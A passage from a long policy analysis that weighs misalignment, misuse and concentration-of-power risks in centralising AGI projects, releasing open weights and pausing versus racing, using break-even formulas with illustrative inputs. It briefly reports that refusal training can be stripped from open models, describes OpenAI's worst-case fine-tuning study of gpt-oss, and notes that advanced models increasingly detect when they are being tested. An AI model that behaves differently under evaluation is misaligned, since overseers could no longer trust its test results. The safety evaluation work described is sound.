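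Hadshar and Davidson are most confident about how centralizing would affect power. A central project would have more resources than any company does now and no western competitor to expose its misconduct. It would have little need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The government could also work more closely with a single project than with each of several, because there is only one president to oversee them. They think these conditions would make a coup easier.

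Good design could limit the damage. Many companies could adapt and sell the project's models, and laws could stop the project from lobbying, buying media companies or keeping its capabilities secret. In one variant, the central project would do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, and more than five private companies would do the rest of the training and deal with customers. But a government can repeal the rules it imposed on its own project, whereas competition limits companies even if no one enforces a rule. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan robust enough to reassure them.

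$b$ also depends on how concentrated power would become without a merger. Some people think a single project is inevitable, because training will become too expensive for more than one developer or because the leader will use AI to improve AI and get far ahead of everyone else. If so, a merger now would add little concentration risk. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the market can support at least two projects as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

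### The break-even for a national project

Hadshar and Davidson had not modelled this trade-off, but the break-even formula gives a simple version of it. In an invented example, a national project cuts misalignment risk by 20% and adds 6 percentage points of concentration risk, with a concentration catastrophe weighted half as bad as a misalignment catastrophe. The project breaks even when the probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 15%. Hadshar and Davidson, whose estimate is under 10%, should therefore oppose it, while someone whose estimate is 30% should support it.

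The table shows the break-even for other invented effects, with the same severity weights.

| Effect of centralising on misalignment risk | 1 point of added concentration risk | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 5% | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cuts it by 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Cuts it by 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
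| Cuts it by 15% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20% | 33% |
| Cuts it by 20% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Cuts it by 30% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% | 17% |

The break-even can vary tenfold within a row, depending on how well the project's designers limit its power. This fits Hadshar and Davidson's view that the difference between good and bad versions of a central project matters more than the choice between one project and several. They would rather improve both options than push for either. A commenter agreed, reasoning that the president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralise but would leave the details to officials who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

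#### If China speeds up

Suppose that less racing between western companies cuts misalignment risk by a fraction $w$, and that China's response then raises it by a fraction $x$. The net cut is

$$a = 1-(1-w)(1+x).$$

If $w$ is 30% and $x$ is 14%, the net cut is about 20%, as for the invented national project. If China's response raises the risk by 30%, the net cut falls to 9% and the break-even probability of misalignment rises from 15% to 33%. If the response raises the risk by about 43%, the benefit disappears, and beyond that no probability of misalignment can justify centralising.

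If a single central project would raise misalignment risk, the people most worried about misalignment should oppose centralising most strongly. For example, the project might raise misalignment risk by 5% of its existing level and add 6 percentage points of concentration risk, counted at half the weight of misalignment risk. Someone who puts misalignment at 5% would then expect a loss of 3.25 weighted points, and someone who puts it at 50% would expect a loss of 5.5.

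Someone unsure how China will respond can use the expected effect on misalignment risk. For example, a 60% chance that centralising cuts the risk by 30% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 10% give an expected cut of 14%. The break-even for the national project is then about 21%. If the two effects were equally likely and equally large, the expected cut would be zero, and even someone certain of a misalignment catastrophe would have no reason to add concentration risk.

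#### What a higher estimate settles

A commenter who thought the analysis otherwise reasonable wrote that its conclusions "hinge entirely" on a low probability of AI takeover. The commenter argued that concentration of power matters only if humans still hold the power. If AI takeover is likely, or if systems go quickly from human-level to superhuman ability, how careful the first project is matters far more than how many projects are close behind it. The commenter did not want the defence department or a private company to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any human group to a permanent loss of control.

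Allowing for futures already lost to AI changes the result only a little, as in the running example. With a starting concentration risk of 5%, this adjustment lowers the national project's break-even from 15% to about 13.7%. The result depends mostly on the commenter's high estimate of AI takeover risk and the assumption that human rule is much better than AI rule.

Forethought replied that even a much higher estimate would not settle the question, because centralising might make the race with China worse, regulation might handle racing between western companies, and some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The first two points concern $a$, and the last concerns the ratio of the severity weights. If human dictatorship and a misalignment catastrophe were equally bad, the national project's break-even would double to 30%. With the invented inputs, a person at 20% would favour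 the project and a person at 5% would oppose it. But the person at 20% could also oppose it if they thought centralising would worsen the race with China, or that dictatorship would be worse than the inputs assume.

### MacAskill's international project

An international project might keep much of the safety benefit while adding less risk of concentrated power. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which the United States and other countries built the first global communications satellite system. He describes the note as work in progress on a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and expects many of its details to be wrong.

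The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential for making advanced chips. The US would provide 52% of the investment and have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values and rules to train into the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. One or more companies would do the work under contract, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

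Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need influence over only a few decisions to get most of the benefit. That makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get bogged down in bureaucracy.

| Feature | Input that changes | Effect on the break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and of the founders | Less added concentration risk | Lowers it |
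| Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds must agree to unlock them | Less added concentration risk, harder theft | Lowers it |
| Leaders of all founding countries can switch off the data centres | Less added concentration risk | Lowers it |
| Members stop advanced training outside the project | Less racing, but no rival to check the project | Could go either way |
| Training runs 3 to 10 times larger than otherwise | More time to slow down later, but AGI arrives sooner | Could go either way |
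| Countries outside the project that stop advanced training share its profits and can use its models | Less racing | Lowers it |
| Several governments manage the project | Slower and perhaps worse decisions about safety | Raises it |
| New arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first | Less permanent concentration of power | Lowers it |

Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its rules. The switches and the divided weights are a partial answer. If the US tried to take over, other governments could shut down the computers, half of which would be on their own territory. The voting rules are a weaker safeguard. Companies could buy some of the 23% of shares left for later investors, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage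 points, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds threshold alone. Only the founders' separate veto would then limit it.

MacAskill gives no probabilities. For illustration, suppose the international project cuts misalignment risk by 15%, less than the national project would because more governments must agree, and adds only 2 percentage points of concentration risk. It then breaks even at a misalignment risk of 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.15, or about 7%. If there were a 25% chance that the safeguards failed and the project added 6 points, the expected addition would rise to 3 points and the break-even risk to 10%.

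#### Choosing among three options

A central project can be better than several competing companies and still be worse than another kind of central project. The table shows the net benefit, in percentage points, of each of the two invented projects compared with leaving several companies in place. Concentration of power counts half as much as a misalignment catastrophe, which counts in full.

| Probability of misalignment | National project | International project | Best option |
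|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.6 | −0.7 | Several companies |
| 10% | −1.0 | +0.5 | International project |
| 20% | +1.0 | +2.0 | International project |
| 50% | +7.0 | +6.5 | National project |

The national project is better than the international one only if the probability of misalignment is above 40%, where its extra 5% cut in misalignment risk outweighs its 4 extra points of concentration risk. Someone who puts misalignment at 20% should prefer an international project, but should support a national one if the only alternative is several companies. Published estimates of AI catastrophe, which are not all estimates of misalignment, range from well below 7% to above 40%, so they could support any of the three choices.

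MacAskill thinks the US might join an international project to share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also press it to join by threatening to withhold the machines that chip factories need. He expects this pressure to work better if American leaders believe that AI will soon improve itself very fast, but he thinks they probably won't believe this.

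An unsuccessful campaign for an international project could also lead to a national one. For the person at 10% in the table, the campaign could gain 0.5 points or lose 1. If it is certain to produce one project or the other, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an international project is above two-thirds.

MacAskill tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. He worries that it could be bureaucratic, lead to bad decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. His conclusion is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's, because they assessed centralisation under the US government, while he designed his version to reduce the risk that concerned them most.

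A global project that included China could remove the race between the US and China, which no American regulator can do. In the comments, Hadshar and Davidson thought the argument for such a project was probably stronger than the argument for merging only the American projects, but they thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to it. MacAskill gives the same reason for not choosing a project led by the United Nations, and adds that it would require concessions to authoritarian countries.

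### What the US government has done

The United States has not merged its AGI developers, and its recent measures treat them as separate companies. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that it brings together government, technology companies and universities to turn federal data into scientific discoveries. The Department of Energy will build the research platform with its national laboratories, according to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025). The mission pools data and computing power for science but does not ask companies to stop building AGI separately.

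In September 2026 Trump and six companies signed an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. In November the Justice Department launched a task force against criminals and foreign agents who might misuse or compromise American AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche promising that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

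By December the companies had agreed to deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. If these audits work, they reduce the misalignment risk that remains under several companies, so a merger would have less risk to remove. If they reduced this risk by 10%, as in the earlier illustration of regulation, the national project's cut to it would shrink from 20% to 11%, and the project's break-even would rise from 15% to 27%. But the agreement does not regulate how fast companies develop AI, so most of the danger from racing may remain.

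Public ownership could have the opposite effect. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the 50% figure but supported public ownership in general, and that Trump spoke of a possible "partnership with the American public". If its shares carried votes, a fund that owned half of every leading company might be able to direct them all, which would come close to a central project without a merger.

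Federal ownership is already spreading outside the AGI companies. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such deals, counts 40 deals that the administration has announced or completed. It quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who said that stakes in the AI supply chain could give a future president important leverage over the industry. If power over AI is moving towards the White House anyway, a merger would add less concentration risk. If it added 4 points instead of 6, the national project's break-even would fall from 15% to 10%, although the country would be no safer from a dictator.

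## Releasing the weights of frontier models

Publishing a frontier model's weights lets anyone download, run and change the model. This could reduce concentration of power, whereas a central project would put the most capable AI in one organisation's hands. But a release also gives terrorists and criminals a copy that no company supervises. Whether a release is worthwhile depends largely on how soon someone else would have published a similar model anyway, and on how bad a mass-casualty attack is compared with a lasting dictatorship.

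### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that offers a model only through its own website or interface can see how people use it, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce and easy for a criminal to ignore. Restricting downloads to approved people doesn't reliably help either. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked in March 2023.

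A developer that mistakenly withholds a model can still publish it a few months later, but it can't take back a model it has published. This is a reason to wait if the developer expects to learn something useful soon. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes its models, adds that a model can become safer to release over time as defences against it improve.

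### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues examined the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to what people already face from closed models, web search and other existing tools. A model that repeats Wikipedia's explanation of a pathogen adds almost none, even if its answers look alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They claimed only that those studies were too incomplete to show an added risk, not that they were wrong.

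"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reports preliminary analyses of two harms. Open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They added considerably to the danger from fake sexual images of real people, which non-experts could now make easily.

The US government took the same approach that year. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended that the government watch for new risks from open models but not immediately restrict them. It based this on the specific risks of open weights rather than the risks of AI in general, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The recommendation covered the systems available at the time, which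 were far weaker than today's.

Marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and ignores what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed. They also leave out AI takeover, which they regard as speculative.

### The case for release

People can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their work and pay only for the computing. The developer can't later change or retire their copy. Some safety research, including some of the British government's own, also requires the weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments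 on them.

For ranking the three risks, the most important benefit of open weights is that they check concentrated power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and won't do for everyone who uses it. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could end up in a few companies, leaving nobody else able to understand or govern the technology. Open weights also let outsiders inspect and revise the choices a developer made in training. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restricting open models could make it easier for governments to interfere with people's access to information.

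Exclusive access to a model is one route to a coup, and it would be less of an advantage if the model were widely available, because no president or company head could switch off other people's copies. But a plotter can download the same model and may also control a stronger closed one. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce concentration among the companies that supply computing power and specialised chips, and many users of large models would still depend on those companies. None of these supporters estimates by how many percentage points a release would reduce the risk of lasting concentrated power.

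### The case against release

Once people have downloaded a model, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse harmful requests, and they can often remove that too. Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that British and American government testers found the same with Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that helped with offensive cyber work without refusing.

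Open models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese. Low prices help both defenders and attackers, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated searches for software flaws a low rating, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The newest evidence makes that rating less reassuring. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Closed models may be able to do the same, but their developers have a chance to notice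 and intervene.

AISI describes the period before open models catch up with closed ones as preparation time. In that time, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A company that released the weights of a frontier model would end that period immediately.

### How developers have judged their own releases

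OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how an altered version would behave. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further to do as well as possible on tests of biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

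OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level on OpenAI's risk scale, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's High capability level. OpenAI's closed model o3 was also below High, and the altered model beat it on only one of the main biology tests, by a single point. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

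The answer to the second question was less clear. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, but the altered version was generally the strongest open model tested. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered version scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier.

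That comparison probably overstates the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training. It may also understate the risk, because they looked only at test scores, and a model that is easier to run or modify could be more dangerous than an equally capable rival. They also found that filtering the training data had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained without that reduction.

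Thinking Machines used a similar test for its Inkling models in July 2026. It compared them with existing open models, had four outside organisations test Inkling, and trained the models further to look for worst-case abilities. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. The company noted that matching existing models was not enough to show safety, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use.

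In December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy that makes such comparisons a formal rule. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, describes three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level | Ability compared with existing models | Condition for publishing the weights |
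|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the best open model, below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the company's limit |

DeepSeek tests the weights without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download a model won't have those filters. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company intends to keep publishing weights, but won't go ahead with a release if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The policy is voluntary, and 刘 cautions that commercial interests may conflict with it.

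All three companies judged or will judge their own products, and all three compare them with models that are already available. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases can still gradually reach a dangerous level, even if none is much more capable than the one before. Suppose each new open model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event over the previous best. Every developer can truthfully call its marginal risk small, but after twelve releases the yearly risk has risen by 1.2 points. DeepSeek's L1 has the same problem, because the bar rises whenever any company publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek's safety tests and the margin required at L3 provide a fixed limit, as OpenAI's High level did.

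Comparisons made on release day can also become outdated. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), people may later modify a model in ways that weaken its protections, and the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework recommends setting explicit triggers for further evaluation, and reserves the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier.

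### How far open models lag

A marginal-risk study like OpenAI's in effect tests whether a release makes a dangerous ability available sooner. Publishing a model no better than existing open ones barely does this, but publishing the best closed model in the world would make its abilities openly available sooner, by roughly the time open models take to catch up.

Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. That is a gap of 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

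AISI's July 2026 estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking combines two results. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on short tasks that test particular skills. On a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's separate cyber index gave a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

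Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in May, then models that are 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Kimi K3 set a new record for open models on hacking tests but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. These lags measure the age of the closed models that open ones now match, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

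### When a release turns from harmful to beneficial

Suppose a release brings forward by four months a capability that adds 1.2 percentage points a year to the chance of a mass-casualty event, the upper figure from the biosecurity forecasts in the section on misuse. The release then adds 1.2 × 4/12, or 0.4 points. Let $u$ be the yearly added risk, $t$ the number of years by which the release brings the capability forward, and $w$ the severity of a mass-casualty event as a share of the severity of lasting concentrated power. The release breaks even when it lowers the risk of concentrated power by

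$$g^{*} = u\,t\,w.$$

If the release lowers concentration risk by more than $g^{*}$, it does more good than harm. The third column of the table gives the corresponding break-even probability for a release that cuts concentration risk by 1% of its existing level. The 1% is illustrative, like the other inputs.

| Severity of a mass-casualty event relative to concentrated power | Fall in concentration risk needed | Break-even probability of concentrated power |
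|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 points | 4% |
| 0.01 | 0.004 points | 0.4% |

The cut in concentration risk needed to justify a release ranges from 0.004 to 0.4 points, depending on the severity weight. Anyone who expects a cut above this range should support the release at all three weights, and anyone who expects a cut below it should oppose the release at all three. A cut of 0.1 points, for example, justifies the release only if a mass-casualty event is less than a quarter as bad as lasting concentrated power.

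The third column shows when disagreement about the probability of concentrated power matters. One person might accept the Delphi study's 18%, while another thinks lasting control by a small group is only a tenth as likely. Both should oppose the release if the two catastrophes are equally bad, and both should support it at a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 0.1, the first should support it and the second should oppose it.

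The 1.2 points come from forecasts about epidemics, so the right weight depends on how someone values recovery. If 1 in 100 epidemics would destroy humanity's prospects, as in the earlier illustration, and concentrated power would destroy half the value of the future, the weight is 0.02 and the release needs to cut concentration risk by only 0.008 points. Someone who expects most dictatorships to collapse within a few decades would use a much higher weight.

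The estimate of 0.4 points is probably too high for most releases because it assumes that the published model provides all of the added danger and that nobody could have obtained similar help from a closed model. The four-month figure also comes from a measure of general ability, and AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other fields. If the true yearly increase were 0.12 points, every required fall in the table would be a tenth as large.

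Misalignment can affect the result too. Suppose research on the open model would cut a 10% misalignment risk by one five-hundredth, or 0.02 percentage points, and misalignment counts twice as much as concentrated power. That benefit is worth 0.04 weighted points, enough to cancel the harm at a weight of 0.1 even if concentration risk doesn't fall. For someone who puts misalignment risk at 2%, the same proportional cut would cancel only a fifth of the harm. Releasing the weights could also raise misalignment risk, because nobody could recall an open model that turned out to be misaligned.

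### If no comparable open model is coming

The four-month figure rests on the assumption that another developer will soon publish a similar model. That is reasonable for a model close to the best open ones, most of which are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). An American company that held such a model back would not keep the capability from anyone for long. The assumption is less safe for a model as capable as the best closed ones, because DeepSeek's policy would subject its own models at that level to its strictest conditions, and other companies might also stop publishing their best models.

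The table shows how the required fall in concentration risk changes as the wait for a comparable open model gets longer, with the yearly added risk fixed at 1.2 points.

| Time until a comparable open model | Added chance of a mass-casualty event | Fall needed at weight 1 | At weight 0.1 | At weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 4 months | 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 0.04 | 0.004 |
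| 7 months | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 2 years | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| None within 5 years | 5.9 points | 5.9 points | 0.59 | 0.059 |

The answer changes little within the range of measured lags. But if no comparable model would appear for five years, a release has to reduce concentration risk about fifteen times as much to be justified as it would if one appeared in four months. A cut of 0.1 points justifies the release at any weight below 0.25 in the four-month case, but only below about 0.017 in the five-year case.

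Even a small chance that nobody else will publish a comparable model can account for most of the expected added risk. An 80% chance of a comparable model in four months (0.4 points of added risk) and a 20% chance of none for five years (5.9 points) give an expected added risk of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 5.9, or 1.5 points. Almost four-fifths of that comes from the less likely case. A developer who argues that someone else will publish anyway therefore needs to be nearly certain of it.

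The benefits of a release may also last longer when no other open model is coming. If the released model is the only strong one outside a few companies, it checks their power for five years instead of four months. If it reduced concentration risk at a steady yearly rate, the wait for the next open model would affect benefits and harms about equally and would hardly change whether the release is worthwhile. The release would then break even if concentration risk fell by 1.2 points a year at weight 1, 0.12 at weight 0.1 and 0.012 at weight 0.01. A longer wait would count much more against release if the benefit were concentrated in a short period, such as a contested election, while the danger continued for years. It would favour release if defences against epidemics and cyberattacks improved quickly, since most of the harm would then come early.

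Developers can also choose when to publish. If a company expects a comparable open model in four months and waits three months, its release brings the capability forward by one month and adds 0.1 points instead of 0.4. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a similar approach. American companies would get antitrust relief so they could cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests opening access in stages, for example by giving vetted defenders a model first. Waiting reduces the danger by giving defenders time to prepare, but it also weakens the check on power by leaving the strongest systems in a few hands for longer.

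## Pausing frontier AI when a rival may take the lead

A country that pauses its most advanced AI work gains time to make its systems safer, but a rival that keeps going may overtake it. A pause can be unilateral, where one country or company stops alone, or coordinated, where rivals agree to stop together. Either can come early, while AGI is still years away, or late, when a developer already has AGI and delays using it. Several people have modeled the choice between pausing and racing, and their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger a race adds and whose lives to count.

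### The case for racing, worked by hand

A simulation posted on an online forum in 2024 compared two American policies towards transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The United States could race China to build it, or abstain and let China build it more slowly. The simulation is a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and averages the results. Multiplying the average inputs by hand gives nearly the same answer. The model scores outcomes on a scale where extinction is 0 and a world in which an international consortium builds the AI without hurry is 1.

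| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value without a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| The US abstains and China builds it | 15% | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| An international consortium builds it | 2% | 1 | 0.980 |

If the US has a chance $w$ of winning, a race is worth $0.855w + 0.640(1-w)$. Abstaining is worth 0.723, so racing is better when $w$ is above about 38%. At an illustrative 55%, racing is worth 0.758, slightly more than abstaining.

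Racing scores higher than abstaining because the model gives it almost no safety penalty. With a 55% chance of an American victory, the average chance of catastrophe in a race is 0.55 × 10% + 0.45 × 20%, or 14.5%, slightly below the 15% from abstaining. If only the risk of catastrophe after an American victory rises, racing stops being better once that risk passes about 17%. But if all three risks rise in proportion, racing always scores higher. With every risk doubled, racing is worth 0.634 and abstaining 0.595. A person can therefore have a far higher p(doom) than the model's creator assumed and still favour racing, provided they think abstaining is about as dangerous.

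The published inputs were meant to represent a typical reader. The creator's own estimate was a roughly 60% chance of catastrophe, mostly from races, and 45% without a race. If a race carries a 60% risk whoever wins, racing is worth 0.353 and abstaining is worth 0.468, so the creator's own estimates reverse the published result.

### How much a race harms safety

Another forum member built a model in under an hour and found that racing destroys about half of the expected value of the future. In a critic's summary of the inputs, racing raises the chance that the US wins from 70% to 75% and lowers the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. With the 2024 model's values for an American and a Chinese victory in a race, racing is worth about 0.23 and not racing about 0.45.

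The critic objected that this model compares racing at full speed with going more slowly, and that the US would have much less than a 70% chance of winning if it paused indefinitely. That is true, but even if China were certain to win after an American pause, a 50% chance of solving alignment would make the pause worth at least 0.40, far above the 0.23 for racing. The two models give different results because one creator assumed that a race leaves the overall danger unchanged and the other assumed that it halves the chance of success.

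A break-even probability makes the disagreement easier to see. Let $z$ be the chance of catastrophe if the US abstains, and suppose a race raises it by a fraction $i$. Let $V_R$ and $V_A$ be the average value of a future without catastrophe after racing and after abstaining. Racing is better as long as $z$ is below

$$z^{*} = \frac{V_R - V_A}{(1+i)V_R - V_A}.$$

If the US has a 55% chance of winning a race, the 2024 model's values give $V_R$ = 0.8825 and $V_A$ = 0.85. The table's last column uses invented, much lower values for a future led by China, 0.50 if China wins a race and 0.55 if the US abstains.

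| Rise in risk caused by racing | Break-even with the 2024 model's values | Break-even if a Chinese-led future is worth about half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 73% |
| 25% | 13% | 51% |
| 50% | 7% | 35% |
| 100% | 4% | 21% |

Someone who puts the risk without a race at 10% should not race if racing would raise it to 15% and a Chinese-led future would be nearly as good as an American one. If they accept the lower value for a Chinese-led future, they should race even if that raises the risk to 20%. The choice depends as much on fears about concentration of power as on fears about misalignment. The 2024 model's high value for a Chinese-led future rests partly on the view that extinction is much worse, and partly on a roughly 35% chance that Americans in charge of the AI would take power for themselves.

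The member who built the quick model also argued that opposing a unilateral pause requires four beliefs: alignment is basically easy, developers outside the US don't care about safety, they would catch up quickly, and they would not slow down if the US did. The critic denied needing all four, and the 2024 model supports the critic on at least the first. In that model, racing is the better choice however hard alignment is, as long as difficulty raises all the risks in proportion.

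### Negotiating while racing

The 2024 model's creator also tested an American attempt to persuade China to join an international consortium. The attempt did worse than racing at a 10% chance of success and better at 20%. The break-even is about 14% by hand calculation, since each percentage point of success replaces 0.723 with 0.980.

These figures rest on the assumption that the US stops racing to negotiate and loses if talks fail. A commenter who favours an international project objected that nobody has to stop racing before a treaty exists. If negotiating does not weaken the US's position in the race, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If negotiating lowers the US's chance of winning from 55% to 50%, the attempt needs only about a 5% chance of success to be worthwhile.

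Another correction favours racing. The model samples the American and Chinese arrival dates independently, although both countries face the same technical obstacles. A reader suggested sampling one date and putting China a year behind, give or take a year. The US then wins about 84% of the time, racing is worth 0.821, and the break-even for giving up the race to negotiate rises from 14% to 38%. But another commenter pointed out that a country with a clear lead can use part of it for safety work.

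Several readers thought the most doubtful assumption was that China would keep developing frontier AI even if the US paused. If an American pause had even a 14% chance of bringing China into a safe joint project, the model would favour the pause. The figure is the same as for negotiating because in both cases the US gives up the race and hopes that China will cooperate. One reader wanted the US to stop and to threaten China with conventional military force if it didn't stop too. The model doesn't include the risk that this threat would lead to war.

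### Whether the rival would stop too

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, uses game theory to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The other inputs are the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the cost of losing control of it relative to the benefit of a safe win.

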